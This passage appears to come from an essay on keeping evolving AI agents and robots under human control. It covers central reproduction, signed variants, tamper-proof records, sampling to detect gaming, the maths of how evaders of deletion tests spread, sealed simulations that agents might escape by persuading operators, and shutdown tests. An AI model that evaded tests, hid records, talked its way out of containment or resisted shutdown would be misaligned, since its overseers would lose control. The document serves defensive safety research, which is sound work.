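Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, imagined physical machines that evolve in the real world and decide for themselves when and with whom to mate. They noted that physical evolution does not strictly require the machines to make these decisions. They also warned that population size, which the programmer sets in an ordinary evolutionary program, would be hard to control in evolving robots, whose population could die out or grow explosively.

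Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) recommended in *Robot Evolution* that robots not control their own reproduction. A robot's "genome" is a specification file. Software creates a new file by mutating one parent's file or mixing two parents' files. 3D printers then make the body parts, and robot arms assemble them with ready-made motors, sensors and batteries. If all of this happens in one reproduction centre, operators can count the robots, limit how many are made per day, test each one before release, and halt evolution by shutting the centre. This mainly guards against robots multiplying until they use up space, energy or raw materials.

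*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) also proposes that people control AI replication, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that central human control has to be "absolute and complete". In the example run, the operator could remove the agents' ability to copy themselves and make them request copies from a separate routine. The run normally makes about 10,000 copies a minute. If the routine made only 100,000 a day, the run would slow from 1,440 generations a day to ten. That would leave time to inspect the agents but give up most of the speed that makes simulated evolution attractive.

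Central copying amounts to breeding only if the operator also decides which requests to grant. If the routine copies every agent that has collected enough processor time, no person decides what reproduces. In Schmidgall and Hays's experiments, the program did all the copying, but selection was still open.

Robots might escape this control by finding another way to reproduce. Eiben and colleagues call this the "Jurassic Park scenario" and consider it very unlikely, but as a safeguard they suggest making robots depend on an ingredient that people supply. Software needs such a safeguard more than robots do, because a robot needs motors and batteries to reproduce, while a program needs only somewhere to write its code. Rana and Singh want agent variants to be signed and revocable. A computer could then refuse to run any copy that lacks the operator's digital signature, and the operator could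 withdraw the signature from a variant that turned out badly. This works only on computers that check for signatures.

To detect unauthorised copying, the operator can compare the number of agents running with the number the routine has made minus the number it has deleted. An extra agent means control has failed. The comparison is worthless if the agents supply the figures. Eiben and colleagues think robots are more likely to evade control by withholding their data than by reproducing in secret, and they propose a compulsory recorder like the one in an aircraft. In the example run, the host computer should keep the record where agents can't change it, and the operator should treat any gap in it as a reason to pause.

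### Which traits selection favours

The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that systems selected for their own reproduction would defer to another species such as ours. He adds that people keep some control if they select for particular kinds of action. This is the argument for breeding AI systems, but the weakness of breeding is that people have to specify the actions they want.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to show how such specifications fail. If the robot is scored only on whether it reaches its destination, it may knock over a vase on the way. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it may make new messes. Similarly, when colonial officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails to get rid of rats, residents began farming rats.

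Lehman suggests two ways to reduce side effects without listing everything an agent shouldn't damage. The score could penalise changes to the surroundings, or it could reward a good enough result instead of the best possible one, since extreme optimisation may cause many of the side effects. For example, an operator who rewards agents for sorting lists could cap the reward at 100 lists a minute, so that an agent would gain nothing by taking processor time from other programs to sort more.

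People can catch faults that a formula misses, and Lehman thinks some form of breeding by hand could help with nearly all the safety problems he reviews. But people tire of judging agents, and at ten seconds per agent, one generation of the example run would take nearly 28 hours. The operator could train a model to predict her judgements and let it choose the parents, but the agents could then exploit the model as they would any other fitness measure. Her own judgement is also easy to fool if she is in a hurry. For example, if she only glances into a room, a cleaning robot might hide the dirt under the rug.

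A researcher can thoroughly examine a random sample of agents to check whether they are gaming the score used for selection. If she inspects 100 agents, she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 3 per cent of the population, provided she can recognise the fault. If the score keeps rising while the results of thorough inspection do not improve, selection is probably favouring something other than what she wants.

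Offspring need testing as well as their parents, because a mutated copy of a safe agent may be unsafe. Using smaller mutations and choosing lineages whose offspring usually resemble their parents would make this less likely, but would also slow the search for large improvements. Eiben and colleagues apply the same reasoning to values that designers build into a robot, such as having no wish to reproduce independently. Later generations may lose those values, so the centre would have to check every new robot for them.

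### When removal is incomplete

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. Trying to delete every agent that has a dangerous trait can therefore fail if the deletion program misses any. In the earlier example, the program could not detect one mutant, and that mutant's descendants made up half the population after two purges.

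How fast such evaders spread depends on the fraction *d* of the other agents that researchers remove in each generation. Suppose that all 10,000 agents have the unwanted trait, but one agent and its offspring pass the test for it. If the agents otherwise reproduce equally well, the ratio of evaders to the rest grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − d)

per generation. The evaders start at a ratio of 1 to 9,999 and make up half the population when the ratio reaches 1.

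| Share of the others removed each generation | Growth in the ratio per generation | Generations until evaders are half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.11-fold | 87 |
| 50 per cent | 2-fold | 13 |
| 90 per cent | 10-fold | 4 |
| 99 per cent | 100-fold | 2 |

If an evader exists, harsher removal therefore makes it spread faster. Someone who looks only at the test results would think the removal is working, because the share of agents that fail falls towards zero.

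Now add a harmless mutant, which passes the test because it really lacks the trait. Let *h* be the fraction of its reproduction that an agent loses by being harmless, for instance because the trait helped it get processor time. Let *e* be the fraction that an evader loses through the effort of evasion. As long as both fractions are smaller than *d*, both mutants gain on the ordinary agents. In each generation, the ratio of harmless agents to evaders changes by a factor of

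(1 − h) ÷ (1 − e)

Raising the removal rate *d* clears away the ordinary agents sooner but does not affect which mutants replace them. If harmlessness reduces reproduction by 5 per cent and evasion reduces it by 10 per cent, and both kinds of mutant start in equal numbers, harmless agents outnumber evaders by 100 to 1 after about 85 generations, which take less than an hour and a half. If the two reductions are swapped, evaders outnumber harmless agents by the same ratio after the same time. Chance also matters at the start, since a single mutant of either kind can easily die out.

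Researchers therefore gain more by changing how much harmlessness and evasion reduce reproduction than by removing more agents. Suppose harmlessness reduces an agent's reproduction by 10 per cent and evasion reduces it by 5 per cent. If a second, different test catches just over 5 per cent of the evaders in each generation and spares the harmless agents, harmless agents start to increase relative to the evaders. Extra processor time that raises the reproduction of harmless agents by about 6 per cent has the same effect, but only if the researchers can tell them from the evaders. Lo and Zhao's model of penalties depends on a similar comparison between complying and merely looking compliant.

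A later mutation might reduce these disadvantages and still let an agent pass both tests, much as Ofria's programs evolved a new way past his improved test. The researchers should therefore keep at least one test that never affects which agents reproduce. Selection can't favour passing such a test, although agents may still pass it by accident or because it resembles the tests that do affect reproduction. If agents keep improving on the tests used for removal but not on this one, they are probably evading those tests.

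### What the simulated world rewards

In an open-selection run, the operator doesn't choose which agents survive and has to influence selection through the environment. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, explored this approach in *Shaping Safer Goals*, a 2020 series of posts. He expected much of the pressure on agents trained in rich, shared environments to come from their interactions with one another rather than from a score, so he looked for structural changes to the environment that would favour safer behaviour. One of his ideas was to select for obedience by creating conditions in which agents do well by following instructions.

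In the example run, the operator could tell some agents where processor time will become available and let them instruct others. Agents that followed good instructions would leave more copies. But they might evolve to obey whoever brings them processor time, or only other agents, rather than the operator. She could test for this by giving an instruction that brings no agent any processor time, to see whether they obey only when they gain from it.

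*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why control through an environment is so indirect. It distinguishes what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue if they can learn. In the example run, the operator might want safe and useful list-sorters, while the run rewards surviving copies and the agents come to seek processor time. The outcome can depart from her intention at each step. The paper compares the experimenter's position to that of someone who regulates an economy rather than someone who designs a product.

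Where an operator can select directly for a trait, she should probably not rely on agents' interactions to produce it. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations by observing tameness directly and choosing the parents accordingly. By contrast, the people who brought cane toads to Australia hoped that the toads' interactions would help, but the toads did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. Similarly, an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Ecoffet and colleagues take from these cases that later shaping can work well, but that people should be humble about predicting what happens in a complex ecology.

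But tight control can limit what evolution discovers. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society where scientists study and share whatever they like with one where a central agency decides what they study. The free society would probably discover more, including weapons. Similarly, an experimenter who wants evolution to find something she could not have designed can't restrict it to outcomes she foresees. Ecoffet and colleagues add that it may even be desirable for agents to depart from what the search rewarded. People value love, justice and creativity for their own sake, and a society that pursued only reproduction would abandon much of this as inefficient. This is a good reason not to treat every departure as a failure, but it doesn't ensure that evolved agents would depart in ways people like.

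A designer can measure how much influence she has over the outcome before the stakes are high. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a system for a fixed time and then splitting it into several copies that share a history but have different random events afterwards. She could, for instance, save the example run after 1,000 generations and continue it 40 times, 20 of them in a world that rewards sharing. If sharing becomes common in nearly all of those 20 and rare in the others, the reward probably works. If the results vary as much within each group as between them, chance matters more than her design.

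However, even if none of the twenty runs produces a harmful result, the true rate of harmful results could still be almost 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The operator would also need to repeat the experiment as the population evolves, because a reward that shaped simple agents may not shape their descendants. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance that once suited an open-ended system may become ineffective as the system changes, so people have to keep updating it.

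### What the agents can know and reach

Chalmers discussed how AI might come to exceed human intelligence in a 2009 talk. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he compared simulated evolution with direct programming, brain emulation and learning, and said evolution was "where my money is". He also thought the safest route would be evolution inside a virtual world that people create and monitor.

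Chalmers argued that AI systems with physical bodies could compete with people for space and energy and could injure them. In a simulated world, AI systems can act freely without acting directly on ours, so people can study them in many situations before deciding whether to give them any access to our world. Ideally nothing would leak out of the simulation, which Chalmers called a "leakproof singularity". One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulation.

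Chalmers concedes that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless. A simulation that nobody observes is useless, and once people observe it, information from it reaches our world and affects what they do. People also control the exit, so a system that understood them could persuade them to open it, perhaps by describing the diseases it could cure. People therefore have to keep information about themselves out of the simulation, as well as keeping the systems in. Even the design of the simulated world might reveal something about its makers. Chalmers thinks that a system far more intelligent than people would almost certainly escape if it wanted to, but that sealed worlds could give people useful time to observe systems while they are still weaker.

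Jacob Cannell built on similar ideas in *LOVE in a Simbox is All You Need* (2022), which proposes testing AI designs in sealed simulated worlds whose inhabitants know nothing of computers or of the people watching them. Researchers would compare how the agents treat one another and develop the most altruistic designs. An agent that does not suspect a test has no reason to fake good behaviour for the testers. But agents that are kind to one another may not be kind to people. The experiments with related and unrelated robots suggest that selection can favour helping one's own kind without favouring help to anyone else.

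This protection is unavailable if the run starts from trained language models, which have already learned about computers, people and safety tests. The operator can cut such a model off from the internet, but she can't easily remove what it already knows. A population that evolves from nothing can be ignorant of these things, but it is unlikely to become very capable, given the earlier estimates of how much computing that would take, so keeping it ignorant matters less. Systems trained entirely inside a simulated world, as Cannell had in mind, could in principle be both capable and ignorant, but they would have to do without most of the human writing that made language models capable.

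Limits on what agents can do are useful whatever the agents know. An agent that knows about the internet is less dangerous without a connection to it. The operator can also keep the agents' programs separate from the simulated world, so that agents cannot read or change their own code from inside it. Chalmers notes that many virtual worlds already work this way and that this design uses less computation than simulating brains as physical objects. The separation also makes it harder for agents to improve themselves, which may be an advantage in a first experiment but would rule out research on agents that rewrite their own code.

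Agents' attempts to reach outside the simulated world are the clearest warning that isolation might fail, and the host computer can record them even when they are unsuccessful. A lack of attempts is weaker evidence that isolation is secure, because an agent that plans might wait. Behaviour can also change when agents move to a new setting. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying this by evolving agents in one simulation and testing them in a more accurate one. If agents that were harmless in the first simulation do damage in the second, researchers will find out before the agents can affect anyone.

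### When to stop

Rana and Singh want governments to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI, to determine whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent can rewrite its instructions, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. The assessment covers replication without human help, heritable persistence (later instances keep instructions, memories, tools or code), variation (through rewriting, further training or merging with other models), selection pressure, and access to an environment such as browsers, cloud computers or robots. These five properties overlap with the five conditions in the previous section's table. The example run has every property except access to such an environment.

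Selection pressure includes benchmarks that people choose, as well as user engagement, market success and survival. The list therefore does not separate breeding, in which a person approves what reproduces, from open selection, and an assessor would also have to ask whether anyone gives that approval.

Rana and Singh then propose conditions for releasing a system. It must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, its variants must be signed and revocable, and it must run in a sandbox. Independent software must record its high-risk actions. It must also pass shutdown tests, which the developers specify in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions. Developers of high-impact systems would record each variant's ancestry, including its instructions, memories and tools, so that an investigator who found a dangerous variant could trace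 its relatives.

These conditions are more specific than a general call for human control, but most are yes-or-no requirements, not the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh call for. They don't specify which actions are high-risk or how often a system must pass a shutdown test. They also concern release, whereas an experimenter has to decide when to stop a run whose agents she never intends to release. She could use the same conditions as stopping rules, for example by ending the run if an agent without a valid signature appears.

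A shutdown test can select for agents that resist shutdown if the survivors go on to reproduce. The operator can avoid this by testing a saved copy of the population and deleting the whole copy afterwards, so that the test doesn't affect reproduction in the main run.

The researcher also has to check the population often enough. If half of the detectable agents are removed each generation, evaders make up about 0.3 per cent of the population after five generations and about 9 per cent after ten. A random sample of 100 agents would have about a 27 per cent chance of including an evader after five generations and would almost certainly include one after ten. If 99 per cent are removed, evaders make up half the population after two generations. The example run goes through 1,440 generations a day, so a daily check would be too infrequent. The run should therefore pause automatically every few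 generations and continue only when a person restarts it.

Eiben and colleagues hope that simulations could one day warn operators before a dangerous trait appears. They accept that present methods can't predict real-world robot evolution in detail, but note that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. An operator could make similarly rough forecasts by running copies of a saved simulation ahead of the original. If several copies produce agents that tamper with their records, the operator has good reason to stop the original, even though its agents have done nothing wrong yet.

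Agents may become harder to understand as they evolve. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that tools for examining the insides of neural networks often suit particular kinds of network and need a lot of manual work. If new kinds evolve, the run may replace an agent long before people understand it. An operator could keep the network's structure fixed so that her tools continue to work, though this would limit what can evolve. Otherwise, she could set a rule to pause the run whenever she can no longer use her tools to explain the behaviour of the most common agents.

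If Eiben and colleagues' reproduction centre closes, evolution ends but the existing robots keep moving. Software agents that seek processor time could also keep running after copying stops, so the operator needs a separate way to stop them. But Chalmers thinks that switching off a simulation full of conscious systems would be a form of genocide, and he suggests slowing it down instead. The operator could also save the whole software population and leave it inactive, which ends the immediate danger without destroying anything.

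Lehman writes that researchers usually deal with gaming by correcting the fitness measure and continuing with the same agents, though evolution may exploit the new measure too, as it did with Krcah's toppling poles. Correcting the measure after a stop also does not remove evaders already in the population, and a recent backup may contain them too. If evaders make up half the population after 13 generations, a backup from three generations earlier is already about 9 per cent evaders. The operator would have to go back to a population from before the first evader appeared, which she can identify only if she has kept ancestry records from the start.
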